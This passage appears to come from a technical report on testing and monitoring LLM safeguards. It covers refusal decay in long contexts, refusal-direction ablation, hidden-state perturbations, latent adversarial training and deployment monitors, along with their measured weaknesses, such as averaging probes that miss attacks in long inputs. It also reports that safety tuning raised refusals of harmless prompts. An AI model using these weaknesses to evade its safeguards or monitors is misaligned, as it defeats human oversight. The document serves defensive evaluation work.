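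In this experiment, additional safety training made a 7B reasoning model safer on fragmented requests but also made it refuse many more harmless prompts. The original model responded safely to 34% of fragmented requests, and two safety-tuned versions did so for 55% and 82%. In a separate test, the tuned versions refused 36% and 41% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.6% for the original.

### What developers report about long conversations

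A long conversation differs from a short request surrounded by filler because the user's earlier messages can change what a later one means, and the model's own replies become part of the input. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that violates its safeguards after many messages.

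This statement matters because it reflects experience with a deployed product. But it doesn't give a failure rate or the length at which problems begin. It also can't show whether the model was in a degenerate internal state, was influenced by the meaning of the conversation or had lost track of earlier messages.

OpenAI has since reported improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that the company's latest models at the time stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates or say whether these are relative changes or percentage points. A relative improvement of 50% could mean a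 rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, which would leave very different risks.

A later report, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), describes an internal model built to work autonomously for very long periods. The company found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training for this skill kept the model aligned for longer. It published no figures, but the account suggests that training can reduce the problem.

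System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often include tests of conversations with several turns. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports harmless responses to 99.28% of single messages about suicide and self-harm, without a system prompt. In multi-turn tests on the same subject, the model behaved appropriately throughout 69% of conversations, and 90% with the system prompt of Anthropic's website. The chapter on harmful requests doesn't break down its results by context length, and the card's section on long context is in the chapter on capabilities.

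The lower multi-turn figure doesn't prove that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. The two tests use different scoring, and a longer conversation also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If a model answers each message appropriately 96.4% of the time, however long the conversation has been, it will get through ten messages without a mistake only about 69% of the time.

Shen and colleagues prove a more general version for agents. If every risky step has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation in $n$ such steps is at least

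$$1-(1-\epsilon)^n$$

If each step independently has a 1% chance of a violation, a run of 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one. To find out whether the safeguards weaken during a run, a tester has to compare the failure rate per step early in the run with the rate late in the run.

Reports on newer models also don't show how refusals change with the number of tokens. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when the risk comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

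### A test plan

A useful test changes one variable at a time and measures the model's ability as well as its refusals. This plan is for a model that accepts a million tokens.

| Part of the test | Suggested settings | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Length | No filler, then 10,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens | Where behaviour changes, and whether the change reverses |
| Filler | Unrelated prose, realistic tool logs, and random tokens without known glitch tokens | Whether the type of text matters |
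| Position | All filler before the request, or all of it after | Whether distance from the request matters |
| Safety instruction | Only at the start, or repeated next to the request | Whether the model has lost track of a rule |
| Task | A harmful task and a harmless one with similar tools and steps | Whether the model can still do the work |

If the results change sharply between two lengths, the tester should add more lengths in between. Grok 4 Fast, for example, deteriorated mostly between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A separate set of real or simulated conversations should cover gradual changes in meaning, which filler can't reproduce.

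Before scoring anything, the tester needs to check that the model received the whole input, because some services shorten or summarize long histories. The tester can do this by asking a harmless question about a detail near the beginning or by looking at the token count the service reports. Without this check, the tester may conclude that the model failed to follow a safety instruction that it never received.

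A judge scores each run, including those on harmless tasks, as one of five outcomes: immediate refusal, refusal after at least one action, competent completion, partial completion, or failed or incoherent output. The judge should see the request and the agent's actions but not the filler, and should be the same for every model. A person should check a sample at each length, because confused replies are most common at the lengths where the judge is most likely to misread them.

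Smaller changes in the refusal rate take more requests to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in refusals from 80% to 40%, a tester needs roughly 20 independent requests at each length. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290. Repeated runs of the same request are not independent, so 290 different requests provide much more information than 29 requests run ten times each. Running each request three times is still worthwhile because it shows how much the answers vary by chance.

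With 100 harmful and 100 harmless tasks, three fillers, two positions and three runs, the padded inputs for the full plan alone contain about 4.2 billion tokens. An agent that rereads its history at each step would process many more. A smaller first pass with one filler, one position and one run takes about 232 million tokens. The tester can then try the other fillers and positions at the lengths where the results changed.

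A tester who has the model's weights needs to take the activation baseline for these runs from harmless text of the same length, because healthy activations may also change with length. Probes can become less reliable at these lengths, so their readings should not replace the behavioural scores.

With access to the weights, a tester can also isolate the effect of unusual distances. In a model with RoPE, the tester can leave out the filler but give the request position numbers 100,000 higher than those of the system prompt. This puts the two very far apart in the position encoding without adding tokens that compete for attention. If refusals fall, unusual distances are probably part of the cause. If they fall only when the filler is present, dilution or the content of the filler is a better explanation.

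## Judging whether safety training carries over to unusual states

No test plan can include every unusual input, so any judgement about a model's safeguards rests partly on how far safety training generalizes. A common argument predicts that the safeguards will fail before anything else does:

1. Safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the internal states that its examples produce.
2. Unusual inputs put the model into other states.
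3. In those states, abilities learned in pretraining survive better than refusals do.
4. So on some inputs the model can still help with a harmful request but no longer refuses it.

Step 2 is true almost by definition for degenerate states, because safety training examples are mostly coherent requests. People disagree about step 3. Some argue that a distorted state damages all of a model's abilities together, so a model too impaired to refuse a harmful request would also be unable to give useful help with it.

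### Mismatched generalization

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made the best-known form of this argument in *Jailbroken*. They argued that pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so models gain abilities that safety training never covers. They called this mismatched generalization. Their main example was Base64, a standard way to encode text as letters and digits. They encoded 32 harmful requests, asked for encoded answers and sorted the replies by hand.

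| Model | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3% | 6% | 91% |

Without the Base64 encoding, GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5 Turbo each complied with no more than 3% of the requests. The results for GPT-4 and Claude therefore fit the argument, while those for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit the rival view, because it could not read Base64 and so rarely complied or refused when requests were encoded.

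GPT-4's 34% compliance rate depended mostly on encoding both the request and the answer. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, GPT-4 complied with 9% of requests, or about 3 of 32, compared with 1 of 32 for plain requests.

GPT-4 learned to read Base64 in pretraining and seems to process it normally, so Base64 is also not a degenerate state. Mismatched generalization concerns inputs that pretraining covers and safety training doesn't, whereas many degenerate states lie outside both. Very long contexts probably fit the argument best, because developers deliberately train models on long documents and most safety examples are short. Neither kind of training teaches a model much about a glitch token, but the rest of the request may still be intelligible. A harmful request placed before a long repetition fades along with everything else in the prompt, which favours the rival view,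 though a request placed after the repetition may not fade.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether safety training generalizes by combining attacks that a model can resist one at a time. A tester could similarly combine attacks with unusual inputs, for example by adding a known jailbreak to a request that follows a long stretch of repeated text.

### How deep refusals go

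The best evidence for step 1 is about the model's own answers. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their base versions on harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed a lot over the first few tokens and much less after that. They call this shallow safety alignment.

Models probably fail to recover from a half-written harmful answer because safety training rarely includes one. People who write sample replies don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

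Researchers tested whether safety training carries over to unusual states by supplying the beginning of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful output in 42.1% of cases after 5 supplied tokens and 57.0% after 40. They then fine-tuned it on 256 safety examples, many of which began with harmful text and switched abruptly to a refusal. They also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's abilities. The two rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%.

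So training on states that the model had not visited before changed its behaviour there, as step 1 predicts. But it also made the model more resistant to attacks that were not in the training examples. The success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% for optimized suffixes (strings of odd text added to a request) and from 54.9% to 11.3% for unusual sampling settings. Step 1 is therefore too strong if it means that safety training has no effect outside its examples.

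Later training methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Its staged method scored 9.0 on average, compared with 3.3 for standard preference training.

Refusals also don't depend entirely on a few stock words. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified the 50 tokens whose probability safety training had raised most, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Blocking all 50 in Qwen2.5 7B raised attack success only from 33.5% to 41.5%, so about 88% of the safe replies remained safe. However, they refer to the tested model by the name they use for the base version, and the chat version may depend more on these tokens.

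If refusals are shallow, a brief disturbance at the start of an answer may be enough to prevent one. A model that opens with a line of unrelated text and then recovers has passed the point where it would normally refuse, and it may comply if the harmful request still affects its output. A disturbance after the refusal has started should matter less. Even the base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful output in only 2.1% of cases when Qi and colleagues started its answer with an apology and a refusal, compared with 68.6% without that opening. Testers should score the whole answer, because a garbled opening doesn't mean that the rest is harmless.

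### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusals in the hidden states. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through a model and recorded the hidden states at the chat-template tokens that follow the instruction. The difference between the two averages gives a candidate direction $r$, and removing that direction from a hidden state $h$ leaves $h'$:

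$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad h'=h-(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one. They computed a candidate for each layer and template position and kept the most effective one.

Removing this direction throughout the model sharply reduced refusals in all 13 open chat models tested, which had up to 72 billion parameters. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as one about the benefits of yoga. Removing it hardly changed most other abilities. Llama 3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K, though it lost 2.3 points on TruthfulQA.

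This shows that step 3 is possible, since refusals can disappear while abilities remain. It doesn't show that an unusual input will have this effect, because the team chose the direction for this purpose. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given one, so a random push moves the hidden state along the refusal direction by less than 2% of the push's length. If refusal depended only on this direction, random distortion would rarely switch refusal off.

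A misplaced massive activation would act differently, by shrinking the refusal signal during normalization. Suppose a hidden state has a norm of 50 and a refusal component of 10, and a spike of 700 appears in an unrelated entry. The norm rises to about 702, so after normalization the refusal signal is about 14 times smaller than it would be without the spike. Everything else the token carries shrinks by the same factor, as the rival view predicts. The effect on the answer depends on whether the spike reaches the template tokens, where the refusal signal was measured, or stays on the repeated words.

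Arditi and colleagues compared random and optimized suffixes of the same length on 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal signal stayed high with a random suffix. With an optimized suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless requests, and the attention heads that contribute most to refusal shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. Strange text alone did not suppress the refusal signal here, but the experiment covered only one small model and short suffixes.

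Later work found more than one direction related to refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found distinct directions with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes research that separates a direction for recognizing harm from a direction for refusing. A model can therefore recognize a harmful request and still answer it, as the looped model with only one pass did. A tester with access to the weights should measure both signals, since a model that fails to recognize harm may need a different repair from one that recognizes it but doesn't refuse.

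Making a model answer with a letter can suppress refusals, according to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). If the answer format differs between conditions, a tester could mistake the format's effect for that of a distorted state.

### Random distortions of hidden states

The most direct tests of the argument distort the hidden states. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added a vector in a random direction to the hidden state of every token except special tokens, at one middle layer. The vector's length was $c$ times the average hidden-state norm at that layer. At $c=0.75$, a hidden state of average norm becomes about 25% longer and turns by about 37 degrees.

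The test used 1,000 random directions and 100 harmful requests, none of which the unmodified models complied with. At $c=0.75$, Llama 3.1 8B complied in 4.6% of cases, while its MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so the 4.6% were usable harmful answers. This is good evidence for step 4, because refusals weakened before general ability did, although the model still gave a safe reply about 95% of the time.

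At higher strengths, the rival view fits the results better, at least in some models. On a single harmful request, Falcon3 7B complied most often at $c=0.75$, in 3% of cases, and less often beyond that as its output became incoherent. Llama 3.1 8B complied more often as the strength increased, reaching 18% at $c=2$, the strongest setting. The two views may therefore apply to different amounts of distortion. Refusals weaken while abilities survive over a range of strengths, and the width of that range depends on the model.

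Korznikov and colleagues also tried 1,000 directions that stand for recognizable concepts, such as brand identity. Of these, 817 made the model comply with at least one of 100 requests, but the average compliance rate was again only 4.6%.

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found much higher rates in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*. While the model wrote its answer, they added random vectors about as long as the hidden state at one layer. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on 100 harmful requests at the most vulnerable layer. The team calculated the "chosen" directions to make a harmful answer more likely.

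| Model | Random, base version | Random, chat version | Chosen, chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 41% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55% | 45% | 74% |

The gap between the base and chat versions suggests that safety training partly carries over to these states. The gap is much smaller for Qwen than for Llama.

The longer vectors and the choice of the worst layer probably explain some of the difference from the 4.6%. Gu and colleagues also report that 96% of requests succeeded on at least one layer of the Llama chat model. This number should be read with the same caution as the 817, because an independent 10% chance of success at each of 32 layers would give about 97%. Their main results don't include an ability score for the distorted models, so they don't show whether the models kept their general ability.

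Distortion can also strengthen refusals. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) added vectors meant to change some harmless trait in six models. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57% or fell by up to 50%, and the change correlated with the vector's overlap with the refusal direction. The overlap is only part of the explanation. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) cites work in which removing the overlap did not fully restore safety, and Korznikov and colleagues found that the concept directions that caused harm had almost no overlap with the refusal direction.

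### Training for wider coverage

If safety training works best in the states it visits, one remedy is to visit more of them. Latent adversarial training does this by distorting hidden states during training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(\theta;\,h(x)+\delta,\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is the desired refusal, $h(x)$ is the hidden state and $L$ is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to give $y$. The inner step searches for the distortion $\delta$, no longer than $\epsilon$, that most reduces the chance of refusal. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses despite the distortion. In practice, a limited search only approximates the worst distortion, and developers mix in ordinary examples to preserve the model's abilities.

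*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested a version that steers each distortion towards a particular harmful answer. Before this training, supplying the start of an answer jailbroke Llama 2 7B Chat in 27.7% of cases and Llama 3 8B Instruct in 48.8%. The study reported that the training improved resistance to jailbreaks with few side effects and little extra computation. The version that was most robust on average combined this method with other adversarial training.

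*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025) describes a later variant with a calibration step meant to limit unnecessary refusals. Any provider that uses such training should therefore check how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Gu and colleagues tried a simpler method that uses random distortions instead of worst-case ones. Attack success at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28% in Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and from 36% to 13% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The test cases came from the same collection as the training cases, so new kinds of distortion could be harder to resist. In a later version of the work, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (2026), Gu, Huang and colleagues report that the most vulnerable layer moves after robustness training. Retesting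 only the layer that was originally weakest would therefore make the training look better than it is.

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a training method that changes the hidden states a model forms while processing harmful content, so that they point away from the original ones. The training also keeps the hidden states for harmless content close to what they were. When the trained model starts a harmful answer, it loses coherence and often produces nonsense, so the method in effect uses a degenerate state as a safe way to fail.

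That makes test results harder to interpret, because nonsense after a harmful request could mean that the defence worked or that the input had already left the model unable to respond coherently. Matched harmless requests help to distinguish these cases, since a circuit breaker should not disrupt the responses to them. The defence may also depend on the model representing harmful content in the usual way, which a distorted state could prevent. *LatentBreak* (2025), a paper on ordinary jailbreaks, included two models with circuit breakers among its targets and reports success against leading defences.

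### Do artificial distortions resemble real ones?

If latent adversarial training worked perfectly, the model would refuse harmful requests in every state within distance $\epsilon$ of an ordinary one, whether a researcher or a glitch token had caused the distortion. Real training doesn't guarantee this, but it is still useful to measure how far a state is from ordinary ones.

A tester with access to the weights can put the same harmful request into an unusual input and an ordinary one of equal length, then measure the difference between their hidden states at the template tokens after the request. In an invented example, training covered differences up to $\epsilon = 20$. After a long repetition, the difference is 12 at the last template token, which is within that range, but 660 at the repeated words, which is far outside it. The template tokens matter more for refusals, but later tokens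 can still attend to the repeated words, so the tester should report both differences.

Random noise added at one layer is also a poor imitation of real distortions, because it lacks their structure. Long repetition makes a late token look like the first word of a text, which random noise would almost never do. A glitch token changes the input before the first layer, and every layer processes the result. Extreme length changes which tokens attend to which, at many positions and layers at once.

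The failure rate on real inputs may be lower than with random noise or higher than with a distortion in a chosen direction. Real inputs can produce a misplaced spike many times longer than either artificial distortion, and nobody knows in advance how it will affect refusals. Artificial distortions are useful for finding weak layers and comparing versions of a model, but the failure rate on real inputs has to be measured on real inputs.

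### What 300 clean trials establish

The bound for leak tests, about $3/n$ after $n$ clean runs, applies to refusals too. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance that 300 independent trials produce no harmful answer is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

A single failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and two raise it to about 2.1%.

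The bound applies only to the kind of input the tester sampled. In the random-direction tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the compliance rate was 13% for fraud and deception but 0.1% for sexual content. At a true rate of 0.1%, 300 trials would include no compliant responses 74% of the time. A test set with too many requests from resistant categories can therefore show no failures even when the model fails often in other categories.

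An attacker looks for vocabulary entries that weaken refusals rather than sampling at random. Suppose 500 entries in a vocabulary of 100,000, or 0.5%, reliably do so. A tester who tries 300 random entries has a 22% chance of missing all of them. An attacker who tries 1,000 has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one, and can then reuse it.

**Independence.** As in the long-context tests, each trial should use a different request, not a repeat of the same one. But the same request can get different results on different runs. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and 18% to 28% of the prompts switched between refusal and compliance. The trials should therefore use the sampling settings that users get.

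If the judge misses one harmful answer in five, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.2%. Korznikov and colleagues report that 94% of the answers their judge called harmful were harmful. This suggests the judge flagged few harmless answers, but it doesn't measure how many harmful ones the judge missed.

Trials in which the model is incoherent don't test its refusals. If the model can still do matched harmless tasks in only 120 of the 300 trials, only those 120 count, and the bound for states in which the model still works is about 2.5%.

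If evaluators test ten kinds of input and compute a separate 95% bound for each, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can reach 40% when the tests are independent. To have 95% confidence in all ten bounds together, they need about 530 clean trials for each kind instead of 300.

### Evidence that would justify a claim of coverage

The two views make different predictions about what happens as a distortion grows, so a good test increases it in steps. Here is an invented example in which a harmful or harmless task follows a run of repeated tokens:

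| Repeated tokens | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused | Harmful tasks refused | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2% | 95% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 3% | 70% | 26% |
| 4,000 | 45% | 10% | 40% | 27% |
| 16,000 | 3% | 6% | 8% | 3% |

At 1,000 tokens the model is almost as capable as before but refuses far less, as the argument predicts. At 16,000 tokens it can hardly do anything, as the rival view predicts. The danger is greatest in the middle rows, so a tester who ran only the conditions in the first and last rows would miss it and see harmful completions fall from 5% to 3%.

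A developer who claims that safety training covers a kind of degenerate state should first show, from the activations and the output, that the test inputs produce that state. The developer should then test enough steps to include the range where the model still completes harmless tasks. Across that range, the model should clearly refuse harmful tasks about as often as it does on ordinary inputs, without refusing many more harmless ones.

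The developer should also run the base model, or a version from before safety training, on the same inputs. If that version also gives few harmful answers, the low rate may come from the distortion rather than the safety training. The comparison should leave out external filters. Someone other than the developer should choose some of the inputs after training has finished, so that the results don't depend on cases the model was trained on.

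Even a full set of such results supports only a narrow statement, such as "This version refused all 530 harmful requests that followed runs of 1,000 to 4,000 repeated tokens, and it completed 85% of matched harmless tasks."

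## Monitoring inputs and activations in deployment

Even a careful test covers only the kinds of input it includes, so a deployed model also needs checks on live traffic. The first checks should be fast because they run on every request. Slower, more accurate checks can then examine the few requests that look suspicious.

### Checks before the model runs

Looking up each token in a list of known glitch tokens takes almost no time. The software can also replace a listed token with ordinary ones, using the table that Tang and colleagues built. Each replacement can lengthen the message by as many as eight tokens. A message of 1,000 listed tokens could therefore grow to 9,000, so the service should apply its length limit after the replacement.

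A sensible input limit is the longest context at which the developer has tested refusals. Output limits also help because they eventually stop a loop. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Loop* that about 78% of responses in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, had fewer than 400 tokens and over 99.7% had fewer than 2,000. A 2,000-token limit would therefore have cut off less than 0.3% of them. Current agents and reasoning models often write far more, so a provider has to measure normal lengths for each kind of task.

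The simplest repetition measure is the longest run of a single token, but it misses a repeated two-token phrase. Counting the distinct tokens in a sliding window is harder to evade. In a window of 200 tokens, a single repeated token gives a count of 1 and a repeated ten-token phrase gives at most 10, while ordinary prose usually gives more than 100. Server logs and tables of zeros also score low, so the threshold has to be set using harmless repetitive text as well as prose.

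Counting repeated phrases works less well when the copies vary. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) tested a filter on 50 looping outputs from models that take both images and text. The filter flagged an output if the same short sequence appeared more than five times. It caught 68% of the loops when it counted sequences of three items, but only 36% when it counted sequences of seven. Shorter sequences also recur in ordinary long texts, so a provider should measure false alarms too when choosing the length.

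None of these measures would catch the runs of different but related tokens that Yona and colleagues found in Llama 2, so detecting those runs requires checking the activations.

### Why a perplexity filter needs two limits

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th of $n$ tokens. Filters normally flag high values. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), such a filter caught every attack string that an optimizer had produced, because the strings looked like gibberish. An attacker who knew about the filter could almost always get past it by making the strings more probable. A version that scored short windows of text separately was harder to evade.

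Long repetition lowers perplexity. If the model predicts each copy of a word with probability 0.99, the perplexity is $1/0.99\approx1.01$, close to the minimum of 1. A filter that flags only high-perplexity text will miss this repetition, so it needs a lower limit as well as an upper one.

A filter with both a lower and an upper perplexity limit can still fail if it averages over the whole prompt. In a simplified version of the divergence that Nasr and colleagues measured, the first 250 copies of the repeated token have a probability of 0.9 each, and the next 185 have a probability of 0.001 each. The perplexity is about 1.1 in the first stretch and 1,000 in the second, but about 20 over all 435 copies, which is normal for prose. A filter that scores windows of 50 tokens would flag both stretches.

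According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a perplexity filter may need no extra computation, because the model already computes the token probabilities. The check then happens while the model reads the prompt, so a provider that wants the result beforehand needs a small separate model. The paper also warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity, so they may cause many false alarms.

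A perplexity filter also doesn't detect harmful requests in fluent language. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) ran one on 3,000 records at five thresholds, and it flagged none of the records, although 346 were successful jailbreaks.

### Alarms on norms, sinks and loops

Computing the norm of a hidden state with 4,096 entries takes about 8,000 operations, compared with roughly 14 billion for a 7B model to process one token. A provider can therefore check norms at several layers for every token against the separate limits from the activation baseline.

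A limit on the norm that suits single tokens will be too strict for whole texts. If one ordinary token in 1,000 exceeds the limit and tokens are independent, about 63% of ordinary 1,000-token texts will set off the alarm. The provider should record the highest norm in each ordinary text and use those values to set a separate limit for each range of text lengths.

In models similar to Llama 2, the value of the sink neurons should be a more specific sign of repetition than the norm. An attention alarm can check for a new sink late in the text, or for the loss of the usual one at the start. This takes more compute because fast attention software usually doesn't store individual attention weights, so it makes sense to run the alarm only on a sample of traffic and on requests that another check has flagged.

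Norm and sink alarms are still proposals. Yona and colleagues, and later Kiya and colleagues, measured how norms and sinks change during repetition, but they were studying the mechanism and did not test an alarm. There are no detection rates or false positive rates to rely on. (The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a monitor flags.)

Yu and colleagues built RecurrentDetector, which uses a model's activations to detect loops, and tested it on six open models. Once an answer reaches 400 tokens, the detector records which feed-forward neurons are active at each token and finds the other token in the sequence with the most similar pattern. The two patterns match on about 85% of the neurons in ordinary text and more than 95% in a loop. A small classifier then uses these similarities to detect whether the model is looping. This can catch a loop in which a file name changes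 with each repetition, which a search for exact repetition might miss.

The detector caught 83% of loops on average and flagged 2.6% of normal answers. It caught every loop in one Vicuna model but only half in Llama 2 13B. Each check took 0.36 milliseconds, much less than a model typically needs to write a token. These loops came from a search for nonsense inputs that cause them, so the detector may do better or worse on loops that arise in ordinary agent work.

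A false positive rate of 2.6% is too high for a detector that stops answers automatically. If 22% of answers are longer than 400 tokens and the rate holds for them, the detector would wrongly stop about 5,700 answers in every million. A provider could instead use the detector to trigger a second check.

### Distance from the baseline

A hidden state can have a normal length and still point in an unusual direction, which a norm alarm would miss. The Mahalanobis distance can detect this:

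$$d(h)=\sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state on ordinary text, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together. Suppose $h$ has two independent entries with standard deviations of 10 and 0.5. A deviation of 5 in the first entry gives a distance of 0.5, but the same deviation in the second gives a distance of 10.

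For hidden states with 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ contains about 8.4 million distinct values, and the software can't invert it unless the baseline has more than 4,096 recordings. *TrajGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by reducing the hidden states to the directions in which they vary most, then stabilizing the covariance estimate. The reduction may be a poor choice for degenerate states, which could differ from ordinary ones mainly in the directions it discards. A tester should try the distance with and without the reduction. The BoS token needs its own check because its state doesn't vary.

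Even ordinary text has a distance well above zero. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a typical state with 4,096 entries has a distance of about $\sqrt{4096}=64$. The limit therefore has to be based on the distances of the texts held back from the baseline.

### Unusual is not the same as harmful

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), Feng, Srivastava and colleagues measured how much these distances add to a guardrail, which they call a guard model. They trained their own guard models on a restricted set of examples, then tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery and lies about using software tools.

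With thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar harmless conversations, the guard model based on Gemma 2 9B caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 45.7%, a useful but small gain overall. Every method caught less than 20% of the insecure code and less than 20% of the lies about tools. Perplexity did little to detect the lies because a few unusual tokens hardly change the average over a whole conversation.

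The team also translated harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the training examples. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. Adding just 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the baseline reduced this to 7.6% without changing the detection of real failures. This kind of false alarm is easy to fix once someone notices it, but until then the monitor flags nearly every harmless conversation in that language.

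Providers should therefore keep a score for unusual states separate from a score for harmful requests. Adding the two, as in this experiment, hides which one triggered the alert. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measures an input's distance from the average safe example and from the average unsafe one, and labels the input unfamiliar if it is far from both. An unfamiliar input may need repair or a closer look, while a clearly harmful request should be refused even if the activations are normal.

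A distance that works for one model may fail for another. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer either correctly or by a faulty rule, depending on a name in the prompt. They then tried many ways to detect from internal measurements when a model was using the faulty rule. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, particularly arithmetic, but none worked for every model and task. Neither this experiment nor the one by Feng and colleagues included long repetition or glitch tokens.

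### Probes trained on short inputs

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. Running it takes little extra compute because the model already produces those states. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes that now monitor Gemini.

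The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The listed training set had 3,175 examples, all short except for 41 multi-turn conversations. The team then tested the probes on very long inputs, made by placing short requests before, after or among large amounts of public code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe scores every token and takes the average. It missed 13.7% of attacks in short inputs and 99.1% in long ones. Suppose an input of 100,000 tokens contains an attack of 50 tokens that score +4, while the other 99,950 score −1. The average is

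$$\frac{50\times4-99{,}950\times1}{100{,}000}\approx-0.998$$

which is almost the same as the −1 for a harmless text. With an alarm limit of zero, the average would miss the attack. The maximum is +4, so it would catch it.

But a single stray token can also produce a high maximum, and longer texts contain more tokens that might. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the limit, a 1,000-token text has about a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, and a 900,000-token text has about a 59% chance. In the experiment, one probe that used maxima missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1% of harmless long inputs.

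The probe that the team selected takes the average over each group of ten neighbouring tokens and then the highest of these averages. A stray +4 beside nine scores of −1 averages −0.5, which is below the limit, while ten attack tokens in a row still average +4. (The real probe uses learned weights, so some tokens in a group count more than others.)

Another version uses a moving average in which the newest token counts for half. A single token scoring +4 after a long run of −1 scores raises the average to 1.5, so one token can still change it sharply. This may explain its higher rate of false alarms.

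| Classifier | Missed attacks in long inputs | Flagged harmless long inputs | Missed adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Learned weights over all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Same, also trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Moving average, then maximum | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Maxima of 20 learned scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
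| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

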